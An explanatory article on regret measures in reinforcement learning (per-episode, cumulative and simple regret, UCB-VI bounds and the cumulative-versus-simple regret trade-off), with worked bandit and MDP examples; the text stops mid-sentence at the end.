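# Regret measures in reinforcement learning: per-episode regret, cumulative regret and variance across episodes

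## Episodes, policies and the definition of regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. At first it does not know how its environment responds, so it earns less while learning than an agent with full knowledge would. Regret measures this loss as the average reward of the best possible behaviour minus the average reward of the agent's own behaviour. It is used mainly in the theory of online learning, where the agent gathers its data by acting and loses reward through its mistakes as it makes them. Researchers compute regret for one run of the task (per-episode regret) or add it up over all the runs so far (cumulative regret).

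### The episodic decision problem

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states (the situations the agent can be in), A actions, and an episode length H, the number of steps before the task restarts. At each step h, the agent in state s takes an action a, earns a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current step, state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

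In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe an episode k that begins in a random start state. The agent chooses a policy using only what it observed in episodes 1 to k−1, then follows it for H steps and records the states, actions and rewards. The agent does not know the transition probabilities. Theorists often assume that it knows the reward function in advance, which Chen and colleagues say barely changes the difficulty of the problem.

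Jamieson's University of Washington lecture *Online Reinforcement Learning* uses a combination lock as an example. At each of H steps, one action is correct and lets the agent continue, while any other puts it in a dead state for the rest of the episode. The only reward is a 1 for the correct action at the last step. An agent that knows the combination earns 1 in every episode, while one that picks at random from A actions at each step earns 1 with probability (1/A)^H, which is 1 in 1,024 for two actions and ten steps.

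The simplest case of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, which has no states and no sequence of steps. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each episode is a single round in which the agent pulls one "arm" and receives a noisy reward whose mean it does not know. The difficulty comes entirely from the noise in the rewards, whereas in the combination lock it comes from having to find out where actions lead.

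### Policies, values and regret

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: for each step and state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the total reward that it earns in an episode on average. From a given start state s,

V^π(s) = E[ r_1 + r_2 + … + r_H | the episode starts in s and the agent follows π ],

where E stands for the average over the randomness of the transitions and of the policy itself. Averaging V^π(s) over the possible start states as well gives a single number for the policy, V(π). Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can work out values backwards from the last step, since the value of a state is the reward earned there plus the average value of the state that follows. The same backward calculation, taking the best action at every point, yields an optimal policy. Its value is V⋆, and no policy has a higher one from any start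 state.

Per-episode regret is the gap between the best value and the value of the policy in use:

Δ_k = V⋆ − V(π_k),

where π_k is the policy that the agent plays in episode k. Cumulative regret is the sum of these gaps over the first K episodes:

R(K) = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_K.

If only reward matters, no gap can be negative, because no policy beats the best one. R(K) is therefore zero only if the agent plays an optimal policy in every episode, as Jamieson notes. An episode of H steps with rewards of at most 1 has a regret of at most H, so R(K) is at most HK. In the combination lock, the random policy has a per-episode regret of 1,023/1,024.

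In a bandit, each arm's gap is the best arm's mean reward minus its own. Cumulative regret is the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap multiplied by its number of pulls. If an agent has pulled the best arm every time except for 37 pulls of an arm with a gap of 0.1, its regret is 3.7.

Papers differ in how they treat the start state. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) averages over start states, as in the formula for Δ_k above. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) and Chen and colleagues measure each gap from the episode's actual start state. The two versions have the same expected value because the agent picks its policy before it can react to that state. Within a single run they can differ slightly if the policy is unusually good or bad from the start states that occur.

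Both versions of regret depend on V⋆ and the true value of π_k, and the agent knows neither. An analyst can prove bounds on regret or compute it in a simulated environment, but someone watching a real system sees only the rewards.

### Expected values and received rewards

Those received rewards suggest a more direct measure. Let G_k be the total reward that the agent actually collects in episode k. The realised shortfall is V⋆ − G_k, and it splits into two parts:

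V⋆ − G_k = Δ_k + (V(π_k) − G_k).

The first part is regret. The second part is luck, which averages zero for a given policy but can be large, and either positive or negative, in any one episode.

For example, a bandit might have two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The better arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and the worse arm with probability 0.5, so V⋆ is 0.6. Pulling the better arm has a regret of 0, and pulling the worse arm has a regret of 0.1. The realised shortfall is either 0.6 or −0.4 whichever arm the agent pulls, so the reward from one round is almost no evidence of whether the agent chose the better arm.

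Even over many rounds, the total shortfall can differ noticeably from the regret. An agent that pulls the better arm 100 times has no regret, yet its total shortfall has a standard deviation of about 4.9, and in about 18% of runs it ends 5 or more below the benchmark. An agent that pulls the worse arm 100 times has a regret of 10, but it still ends up ahead of the benchmark in just under 2% of runs. In an MDP, Chen and colleagues show as part of a regret proof that the sum of the luck terms over K episodes is typically of order H√K at most. Even an agent that played perfectly from the first episode could have a shortfall of that size.

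Chen and colleagues define bandit regret with the arms' mean rewards because this filters out the noise and keeps regret from going negative. LeanBandits' *Stochastic multi-armed bandits*, a formalisation of bandit theory for the proof checker Lean, also uses mean rewards. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, instead defines regret as a realised shortfall. For an agent that acts in one unbroken stream of T steps, total regret is T times the best achievable average reward, minus the reward that the agent has accumulated.

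The luck terms have mean zero, so expected total shortfall equals expected regret, and an agent that minimises one minimises the other. Osband and colleagues note in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) that minimising regret is equivalent to maximising expected cumulative reward. They prefer to work with regret because it has a natural zero, which regret per episode should approach for any reasonable algorithm, whereas a total reward is hard to interpret without knowing what total was possible.

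### Regret as a random quantity

Using expected values removes the luck of the current episode from Δ_k, but not the luck of earlier episodes. The policy π_k is a function of the data from episodes 1 to k−1, which include random transitions and rewards. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining a learning algorithm as a collection of maps from past observations to policies. If chance makes a good action look bad early on, the agent may avoid it for a long time, which increases Δ_k in each of those episodes. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same problem will therefore generally end with different values of R(K), even if the algorithm is deterministic.

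A crude learner on the two-armed bandit above illustrates this. It pulls each arm once, then stays with whichever gave the higher reward, choosing one at random if they tie. With probability 0.45 it settles on the worse arm. Its regret over 100 rounds is then 9.9, with 0.1 from the trial pull of the worse arm and 9.8 from the remaining 98 rounds. Otherwise its regret is 0.1. The average regret over runs is 4.51, which no single run produces.

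Theorists summarize such a distribution with two kinds of bound. An expected-regret bound limits the mean, E[R(K)]. A high-probability bound is a level that R(K) exceeds with probability at most δ, a small failure probability that the analyst chooses. Dann and colleagues describe this as limiting a quantile of the distribution. The crude learner's expected regret is 4.51, but a bound that holds in 90% of runs must be at least 9.9.

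Going from a high-probability bound to an expected one is straightforward. Suppose R(K) stays below some level F except with probability δ. When the bound fails, regret is still at most HK, so

E[R(K)] ≤ F + δ·HK.

Agrawal, Chen and Jiang (2020), in *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, set δ to 1/(HK), where HK is the total number of steps, which reduces the extra term to 1. But F usually grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so the bound then includes a logarithm of K. Zamir and colleagues avoid that logarithm when K is large by designing an algorithm for expected regret from the outset.

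The step requires δ to shrink as K grows. Dann and colleagues prove that, with a fixed δ, an algorithm can satisfy a high-probability bound on some MDP while its expected regret there grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, a learner that goes permanently wrong in one run out of a hundred can still meet an excellent bound at δ = 0.01, because the bound only has to hold in the other ninety-nine. But the bad run loses a constant amount in every episode, and a hundredth of that loss is included in the expected regret.

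A bound on expected regret, however, limits the regret of a single run only weakly. Because regret is never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that R(K) exceeds E[R(K)]/δ with probability at most δ. For the crude learner with δ = 0.1, this limit is 45.1, which is higher than the maximum possible regret of 10 over those 100 rounds. Agrawal and colleagues point out more generally that a bound on expected regret does not imply a small variance across runs, and they regard the high-probability bound as the stronger guarantee for each run.

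The definition of "regret" varies between papers. Chen, Zamir, Dann, Agrawal and their respective colleagues use the term for the random sum and take its expectation separately when they need it. In the paper on block MDPs (problems in which a few hidden states produce many possible observations), the definition already includes the expectation.

### Three learners with the same regret

Very different sequences of Δ_k can add up to the same total. Dann and colleagues give the example of a drug trial, in which a few severe complications and a great many minor side effects may produce equal regret. A stylised example with three learners illustrates this numerically.

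Three learners each play 100 episodes of a task in which policy values range from 0 to 1 and the best policy has value 1. Learner A always plays a policy of value 0.9, so its regret is 0.1 in every episode. Learner B plays a policy of value 0 in the first ten episodes, with a regret of 1 in each, and an optimal policy after that. Learner C plays an optimal policy except in every tenth episode (10, 20, ..., 100), when its regret is 1. Each learner has a single run with a fixed sequence of regrets, so chance doesn't affect the comparison.

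| | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative regret R(100) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Regret in the last episode, Δ_100 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Episodes with regret above 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Episodes with regret above 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance of Δ_k across episodes | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last row is the variance of the hundred gaps, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. The mean is 0.1 for all three learners. A's gaps all equal 0.1, so their variance is 0. B and C each have ten gaps of 1 and ninety of 0, so the variance for each is (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²)/100 = 0.09. B and C differ only in when the ones occur.

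## Cumulative regret and learning speed

Learners A, B and C all have an average regret of R(100)/100 = 0.1 per episode. How fast R(K) grows determines whether this average falls over more episodes, and theorists use this growth rate as their main measure of learning speed.

### Linear, square-root and logarithmic growth

If R(K) grows in proportion to K, the agent keeps losing the same amount per episode on average, however long it trains. For example, the expected regret of the crude bandit learner that commits to an arm after one pull of each rises by 0.045 each further round, from 4.51 after 100 rounds to about 450 after 10,000.

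Cumulative regret grows sublinearly if the average regret R(K)/K tends to zero as K increases. Chen and colleagues note that online learning theorists call an algorithm with this property "no-regret", a slightly misleading name because its total regret can still grow without limit.

Suppose R(K) = √K. Total regret is then 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000, so average regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Halving the average takes four times as many episodes. If instead R(K) = ln K, total regret is 4.6 after 100 episodes and 9.2 after 10,000, and the average falls from 0.046 to 0.0009. Doubling the number of episodes adds 0.69 to the total, whatever K is.

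Constants also matter. An algorithm with a regret of 50 ln K has a better growth rate than one with a regret of √K, but its total regret is higher until about episode 420,000.

### How an optimistic algorithm achieves √K

Optimistic algorithms were among the first with proven √K regret. Jamieson gives a simple version of the proof for UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar, Osband and Munos introduced in 2017.

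Let Q⋆_h(s, a) be the expected reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and plays optimally afterwards. UCB-VI estimates the transition probabilities and calculates the values of actions from them. The agent can't estimate Q⋆ by averaging the rewards it has received, as it could for an arm's mean in a bandit, because Q⋆ depends on future optimal play that the agent has not yet learned.

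**The bonus.** Before each episode, the algorithm counts where each action has led. If action a in state s at step h led to s′ on 3 of 10 visits, the estimated probability of s′ is 0.3. The algorithm then works backwards from the last step:

Q̂_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + (estimated average of V̂_{h+1} at the next state) + b_h(s, a),

where V̂_{h+1} is the highest Q̂ available at the next state, and the algorithm caps every Q̂ at H. The last term is a bonus for rarely tried actions:

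b_h(s, a) = H √(L / 2n), with L = log(2KHSA/δ).

Here n is the number of times the agent has already taken a in s at step h. The bonus halves whenever n quadruples. During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state, which may be one with a high estimated value or one with little data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bonus covers the error that the estimated probabilities introduce into the average of the true optimal values, for every state, action, step and episode at once. The estimates are then optimistic, meaning that Q̂ is never below Q⋆. This follows by induction backward from the last step, where it is clear. If V̂ is at least as high as the true optimal value at one step, the bonus makes the same true at the step before.

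**Regret and bonuses.** Since V̂ is at least V⋆ at the start of the episode, per-episode regret satisfies

Δ_k ≤ V̂ − V(π_k).

Both terms on the right describe the same policy. They differ only because V̂ includes bonuses and uses estimated transitions. Working through the episode step by step, the difference equals the expected sum of the bonuses that the agent meets plus the estimation errors at the same places. These errors are harder to control than before, since the algorithm calculated V̂ from the same data as the estimated probabilities. Jamieson covers all possible value functions at once, at the cost of a factor √S. Up to a constant, the result is

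Δ_k ≤ H √(S L) × E[ sum over the H steps of 1/√n ].

An episode can therefore have high regret only if its policy is likely to reach actions that the agent has rarely tried. Running that policy increases the counts of the actions it reaches, which lowers their bonuses in later episodes.

**The sum over visits.** Successive visits to one state-action pair at one step contribute 1/√1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. The sum over m visits is at most 2√m. For 100 visits it is 18.6, just below the limit of 20. At each step h, the agent makes K visits in total across SA pairs, and the sum of the square roots is largest if it divides them evenly. That gives at most 2√(SAK) per step, or 2H√(SAK) over all H steps. Multiplying by H√(SL) yields Jamieson's basic bound:

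R(K) ≤ H²S √(8AK log(2KHSA/δ)), with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The √K comes from the 1/√n in the bonus, which is the usual rate at which an average of n noisy observations approaches the true mean.

The bound describes how regret grows but poorly predicts its actual size. For a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below HK, the most that any agent can lose, only after about 8 million episodes. The algorithm may learn much faster than the bound implies.

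### The best possible worst-case rate

Jamieson removes the extra √S by splitting V̂ into the true optimal value, which does not depend on the data, and an error that shrinks with learning. This leaves a leading term of H²√(SAK).

Changing the bonus also lowers the regret bound. The factor H in b_h allows for next-state values that differ by as much as H, though in most states they differ far less. Chen and colleagues analyse a version of UCB-VI whose bonus depends mainly on √(variance/n), using the variance of the next state's estimated value. For a fixed policy, the variances of the true values along an episode add up, on average, to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most H² because the total reward lies between 0 and H. Bounding each step separately would give H³. Using H² instead reduces the leading term to √(SAH³K).

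No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound with a two-state problem. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives no reward and has no exit. In the rewarding state, most actions lead to the zero-reward state with probability 1/H, while the best action does so with probability 1/H − ε/H². Finding the best actions takes about AH³/ε² episodes, and until then the agent loses order ε per episode. If ε is about √(AH³/K), K episodes are too few to find them, and the total loss is of order √(AH³K). Combining many copies of the problem adds the factor S.

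The following table leaves out constants and logarithms. All the bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1 at each step.

| Result | Bound on R(K) | Transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI, basic analysis (Jamieson) | H²S√(AK) | May differ between steps |
| UCB-VI, improved analysis (Jamieson) | H²√(SAK) + H³S²A | May differ between steps |
| UCB-VI, variance-based bonus (Chen and colleagues) | √(SAH³K) + S²AH³ | May differ between steps |
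| MVP (Chen and colleagues) | The smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK | May differ between steps |
| Lower bound for any algorithm (Chen and colleagues) | The smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK | May differ between steps |
| UCB-VI, original 2017 analysis | H√(SAK) for large K | Same at every step |

The bound in the last row is smaller than the lower bound above it because it applies to an easier problem. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, a visit at any step improves the same estimate, and the agent has H times fewer probabilities to learn. This reduces the bound by a factor of √H. Readers comparing bounds from two papers first have to check whether each paper makes this assumption.

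For UCB-VI with the variance-based bonus, the second term becomes negligible only once K exceeds about S³AH³, which is 4 million episodes in the small problem above. The bound for MVP (monotonic value propagation) has no such delay and matches the lower bound for every K, up to logarithmic factors. MVP is a variant of UCB-VI that updates its model only when some visit count reaches a power of two. In the small problem, √(SAH³K) drops below HK at 400 episodes. Chen and colleagues caution that the delay for UCB-VI may be a weakness of existing proofs, since nobody has proved that the algorithm itself is slower. They also list as open the corresponding question for problems with the same transitions at every step.

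### Gaps and logarithmic regret

The lower bound uses a different problem for each K, and the best actions are harder to identify when K is larger. On any fixed problem, the difference between the best action and the next best stays the same as K grows, so an agent can eventually tell them apart.

In a bandit, distinguishing an arm with gap g from the best arm takes on the order of (log K)/g² pulls, because with fewer pulls the error in its estimated mean would be too large compared with g. Each pull adds g to the regret, so the arm contributes about (log K)/g in total. Chen and colleagues derive this for the bandit algorithm UCB, which adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest sum. After UCB has pulled a worse arm more than 8 log(K²/δ)/g² times, the arm's bonus is so small that UCB is very unlikely to choose it again.

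The two rates are consistent. As g shrinks, (log K)/g increases, but an agent that always pulls an arm with gap g loses only gK. The two expressions are equal when g is √(log K / K), and regret is then about √(K log K). Regret is lower for smaller gaps because each mistake adds less to it, and for larger gaps because the agent detects its mistakes sooner.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is also the best an agent can do on a fixed bandit, provided that it learns reliably on every bandit in the class. Their condition is that its expected regret grows more slowly than any power of K on each of them. Without it, an agent that always pulled the first arm would be unbeatable whenever the first arm happened to be best. For arms that pay 1 or 0, the bound on the expected number of pulls of a worse arm is

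E[pulls] ≥ about ln K / KL(worse mean, best mean), for large K.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution rule out another. The proof uses a second bandit that differs only in the worse arm, whose mean is now just above the best mean in the original. An agent that rarely pulls this arm can't tell the two bandits apart, and its regret would be large on the second.

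For the two-armed bandit with means of 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.0204, so a reliable agent must pull the worse arm about 49 ln K times. At 10,000 rounds this is about 451 pulls and a regret of 45, a tenth of the crude learner's 450. The bound only describes what happens as K grows large. At 100 rounds the formula gives a regret of 22.6, although regret cannot exceed 10.

In an MDP, every action in every state has its own gap:

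gap_h(s, a) = V⋆_h(s) − Q⋆_h(s, a),

where V⋆_h(s) is the best expected reward from step h onwards in state s. Jamieson shows that per-episode regret equals the sum of these gaps, each weighted by the probability that the policy takes that action in that state. In the combination lock with two actions and ten steps, every wrong action in a live state has a gap of 1. The random policy makes its first mistake at step 1 with probability 1/2, at step 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, which adds up to the regret of 1,023/1,024 given earlier.

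The UCB-VI proof then needs only one change. Jamieson shows that the analysis can drop an action's bonus from the regret bound once the uncertainty about that action falls below its gap divided by 4H. This happens after about H⁴(log K)/gap² visits, by which point the bonuses total about H³(log K)/gap. Summing over all suboptimal actions gives a logarithmic bound. Optimal actions add further terms because their gap is zero, so their bonuses never drop out. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) reports that Simchowitz and Jamieson showed some dependence on the smallest positive gap to be unavoidable for algorithms of this type.

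These sums run over every state, so they are of little use when the number of states is huge. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study problems in which the transition probabilities, which may again differ between steps, are linear in d known features of the state and action. They prove that an optimistic algorithm called LSVI-UCB++ has an expected regret of at most

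d²H³/gap_min + d⁶H⁵,

up to logarithmic factors, where gap_min is the smallest positive gap. The previous best bound for such problems was d³H⁵/gap_min. They also prove a lower bound of order dH³(log K)/gap_min for any algorithm, so the log K and the H³ are unavoidable. The remaining factor of d seems to be a cost of the exploration method, because a separate lower bound of d²H³/gap_min applies to LSVI-UCB++ and similar optimistic algorithms. The new bound has a large second term, however. With ten features and ten steps, d⁶H⁵ is 100 billion, and Zhang and colleagues improve on all the earlier bounds only if 1/gap_min is at least about d⁴.

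### Limits of cumulative regret as a measure of speed

A bound on cumulative regret does not guarantee low regret in the latest episode. For example, a learner could have a regret of 1 in every episode whose number is a perfect square and 0 in all others. Its cumulative regret after K episodes would never exceed √K, and its average regret over the first 10,000 episodes would be 0.01. Yet its regret in episode 10,000 would be 1, and episodes with a regret of 1 would keep occurring. The average does limit the expected regret of a policy picked at random from those played so far, but that policy may not be the one in use now.

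Efficient algorithms also keep choosing worse actions. On the two-armed bandit, an agent that exactly matched the Lai–Robbins bound would pull the worse arm about 34 times between rounds 10,000 and 20,000. These pulls must become rarer for regret to grow logarithmically, but each one adds as much regret as the first.

Totals are also hard to compare across experiments. A regret of 40 after 10,000 episodes reflects better average performance than a regret of 10 after 100, if the rewards are on the same scale. Measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies regret by 100 without changing the agent's behaviour. Theoretical papers also use different reward scales. Most cap the reward at 1 per step, while the "horizon-free" literature that Chen and colleagues describe caps the total reward at 1 per episode. Dividing all rewards by H turns a bound of √(SAH³K) into √(SAHK), which is the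 same result on a different scale. Some papers also count steps, T = HK, instead of episodes, which turns the original bound into √(SAH²T).

Even with the same K and reward scale, a low total may only mean that the problem was easy. If two arms have means of 0.600 and 0.599, an agent that always pulls the worse one has a regret of 10 after 10,000 rounds. It has learned nothing, yet a very efficient agent has a regret of about 45 over the same number of rounds on a bandit with means of 0.6 and 0.5. Comparing algorithms on the same problem avoids this, and including a random or fixed policy shows how much regret an agent accumulates without learning.

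Learners A, B and C face the same task with the same rewards. The table shows their cumulative regret at several points, assuming each continues its pattern after episode 100.

| Episodes K | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

After ten episodes, B has by far the highest cumulative regret, but by episode 10,000 its average regret per episode is 0.001, while A and C still average 0.1. The curve of R(K) up to episode 100 already suggests this, because B's is flat from episode 10 onwards, although no finite record can prove how a learner will continue. The curve is much less useful for distinguishing A from C, because their cumulative regrets never differ by more than 0.9, even though A makes a small error in every episode and C makes a large one in every tenth.

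## Per-episode regret and the quality of the current policy

Per-episode regret distinguishes A from C, since A's is always 0.1 and C's is either 0 or 1. It measures the quality of the policy currently in use. This is the figure that matters for a patient whom a learning system treats in episode k, because the system's earlier mistakes affected other patients.

### Reading a sequence of per-episode regrets

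If Δ_k falls towards zero, the agent's policies are improving. If it stays flat above zero, the agent may have settled on a suboptimal policy, as the crude bandit learner does in 45% of runs. But Δ_k can also stay flat because the agent keeps exploring at a constant rate. Suppose an agent on the bandit with means of 0.6 and 0.5 has identified the better arm but still picks an arm at random 10% of the time. It pulls the worse arm with probability 0.05, so its policy has a regret of 0.005 in every round, however much data it collects.

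Optimistic algorithms tend to produce jagged sequences instead. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) ran one on a bandit with 100 arms. Its regret spiked whenever it returned to a suboptimal arm it could not yet rule out, and these returns became less frequent over time. They note that in an MDP, performance can drop sharply when the agent starts to explore a new part of the state space.

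A high Δ_k may therefore result from useful exploration. In the combination lock with two actions and ten steps, a systematic agent can guess the whole combination and correct one step after each failure. It sees which action failed, and since there are only two actions, the other must be right. Its Δ_k is 1 until the guess is correct, which takes at most ten failures, and 0 from then on. The random policy has a slightly lower regret of 1,023/1,024. Someone comparing the two during the first few episodes would therefore slightly prefer the random policy, even though an agent that keeps playing it never improves.

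Similarly, Jamieson writes that gaps are typically large in early episodes, when the agent is learning fast, and shrink as its estimates improve. Rewards from single episodes may be too noisy to show this pattern, but a tester with a simulator can run the same policy many times without further learning.

### Simple regret and average regret

Some agents learn in a trial phase and then recommend one policy for later use. Simple regret is the regret of that policy. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are ill patients, so every wrong treatment does harm and cumulative regret is the right measure. A company testing formulas for a skin cream mainly cares about the one it will sell, and a poor formula costs no more to test than a good one.

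*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, draws the same distinction for agents in general. The final policy may matter most if the agent has time to learn safely before deployment. An agent that learns while deployed may never reach an optimal policy, so the reward it collects as it learns may matter more.

Simple regret depends on how the agent chooses its recommendation. The table shows several rules for learners A, B and C after 100 episodes, assuming that each learner used the same policy in episodes with equal regret.

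| | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret, R(100)/100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Per-episode regret, Δ_100 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple regret of the last policy | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple regret of the most-used policy | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected simple regret of a random past policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

C could already know which policy is best but still be exploring in episode 100. Its per-episode regret would then be 1 and its simple regret 0. Bubeck and colleagues separate the two measures by having the agent choose an arm to pull and an arm to recommend in each round. Other authors separate them less strictly. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) describes simple regret as the loss from the last action, so mistakes in earlier rounds don't count.

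A related measure is the probability of recommending the wrong arm. When rewards are between 0 and 1, this probability is an upper bound on expected simple regret, and *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) mentions it as a standard one. The bound can be very loose. If an agent always recommends an arm with mean 0.599 over one with mean 0.600, its probability of error is 1, but its simple regret is only 0.001.

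### Online-to-batch conversion

The last row of the table is an example of online-to-batch conversion, which turns a bound on cumulative regret into a bound on simple regret. After K episodes, the agent picks one of its K past policies at random, with equal probability, and recommends it. Each policy has a 1/K chance of selection, so

E[regret of the chosen policy] = E[Δ_1 + … + Δ_K] / K = E[R(K)] / K.

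If cumulative regret over K episodes is at most C√K, the chosen policy has an expected regret of at most C/√K. Reducing this bound to ε takes C²/ε² episodes, or 400 for C = 1 and ε = 0.05. According to *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022), a learner with regret C·K^α needs about (C/ε)^(1/(1−α)) episodes, so the same example takes 8,000 episodes if regret grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K.

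This guarantee applies only to an average. A random choice among C's policies has a regret of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while each of A's policies has a regret of 0.1. By Markov's inequality, the chosen policy's regret exceeds twice the average bound with probability at most 1/2. Jamieson reduces this risk by repeating the procedure independently and keeping the policy that performs best. With seven repetitions, the chance that every candidate exceeds twice the bound is below 1%, but finding the best candidate still requires testing them against each other.

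The conversion does not guarantee anything about the last policy. For the learner that errs only in perfect-square episodes, a policy chosen at random from the first 10,000 is optimal with 99% probability. But 10,000 is a perfect square, so if training stops at that episode and the current policy is deployed, that policy has a regret of 1.

### The conflict between cumulative and simple regret

Low cumulative regret thus leads to fairly low simple regret. Bubeck and colleagues prove that very low cumulative regret also prevents simple regret from falling as fast as it otherwise could. Suppose that on every bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, an agent's expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times some function f(K). Then for any set of three or more arms whose means are all different and below 1, the arms can be ordered so that

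E[simple regret after K rounds] ≥ (g/2) × e^(−D·f(K)).

Here g is the gap between the best two arms, and D is a constant independent of K. The ordering excludes lucky agents, such as one that always recommends the first arm.

For an agent with logarithmic regret, f(K) is ln K and the lower bound becomes (g/2)·K^(−D), so its simple regret can fall only polynomially. An agent that pulls N arms equally often has linear cumulative regret, but its simple regret falls exponentially if it recommends the arm with the highest average reward. Each worse arm with gap g_i adds at most g_i·e^(−g_i²·K/N) to the simple regret when K is a multiple of N. On the two-armed bandit with means of 0.6 and 0.5, the simple regret is at most 0.0007 after 1,000 rounds and 0.000005 after 2,000, while the cumulative regret is 50 and 100.

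The proof considers the case where the best arm gives no reward at first, so the agent cannot distinguish it from an arm that never gives one. On a bandit where the arm never gives a reward, every pull of it adds to regret, so an agent with low regret on all bandits must stop pulling it after about f(K) attempts. The agent must therefore also stop pulling the best arm when its early pulls give no reward, and may then recommend a different one. The probability of getting no reward from the best arm shrinks exponentially with the number of pulls, but a low-regret agent pulls it only a few times before stopping.

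For example, suppose an agent has three arms with mean rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and abandons an arm after ln K pulls without a reward. The probability that the best arm gives no reward in all of these pulls is 0.4^(ln K), or about K^(−0.92). This is 1 in 560 for K = 1,000 and 1 in 315,000 for K = 1,000,000. For an agent that gave each arm a third of the rounds, the probability would be about 10^(−132), even for K = 1,000. However, if the arm never gave a reward and the best alternative gave 0.5 on average, the second agent's 333 pulls of that arm would add about 167 to its regret, while the first agent's seven pulls would add 3.5.

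*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states that simple regret is at least e^(−C·R), where R is expected cumulative regret and C is a positive constant. It therefore recommends different algorithms for minimizing each kind of regret. One that it recommends for simple regret is Successive Rejects, which divides the rounds into phases and drops the worst-looking arm after each phase. Its simple regret falls exponentially, at a rate that is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

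In practice the conflict may not matter until K is very large. Bubeck and colleagues simulated bandits with 20 arms, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. For moderate K, exploring with UCB gave lower simple regret than pulling all arms equally, because UCB soon concentrates on the best few arms while equal exploration uses only a twentieth of the rounds on each. Equal exploration must eventually have lower simple regret, but by then simple regret is usually tiny, sometimes below computer precision. Bubeck and colleagues therefore say their theorem should be read as an asymptotic result.

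Simple and cumulative regret also don't conflict in the worst case over all bandits, in which the gaps are smaller for larger K. Simple regret then cannot fall faster than order √(N/K), and UCB matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor if it recommends the arm it has pulled most. An algorithm can therefore have the best worst-case rate for both measures, although it can't have the best rate for both on a fixed bandit. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) refers to the worst case when it states that simple regret has no fundamental trade-off with cumulative regret, so it doesn't contradict the result of Bubeck and colleagues, which is for a fixed bandit.

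In MDPs, the penalty for relying on a low-regret algorithm can be much larger. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) constructs problems with S states in which a low-regret algorithm followed by online-to-batch conversion needs on the order of 2^S samples to find the optimal policy. With 30 states, 2^S is about a billion. Moca, an algorithm designed for this purpose, needs only a polynomial number of samples. It deliberately takes very bad actions if they are informative, which a low-regret algorithm can do only rarely. These problems are specially chosen, and *Beyond No Regret* notes that low-regret algorithms remain optimal for finding good policies in the worst case.

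Analysts also cannot simply convert a regret bound for a particular MDP into the number of episodes needed to find a good policy there. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an MDP for which the conversion yields fewer episodes than any reliable algorithm needs.

### Changes between tasks

So far, the recommended policy has faced the same task as the learner. Xu, Zhang and Murphy (2024), in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting*, study what happens when the task changes after learning. An agent first learns online for K rounds of a contextual bandit, seeing some information (the context) before choosing each arm. It then uses the data to propose a fixed policy for a second task. Cumulative regret measures the agent's performance in the first task, and simple regret measures the fixed policy's performance in the second. They focus on a fixed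 policy because many deployments lack the infrastructure and real-time monitoring that continued learning requires.

Their main motivation is mobile health. An app might learn which messages encourage healthy behaviour, and the researchers might then decide that users' response rate should count as well. They might also change the information the policy can use, such as by adding how well the user slept.

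If the task stays the same, the product of cumulative and simple regret has a lower bound that does not depend on K, apart from logarithmic factors. This allows the best rates for both, √K and 1/√K. With changes to the rewards or to the available policies, Xu and colleagues prove a stricter bound in the worst case:

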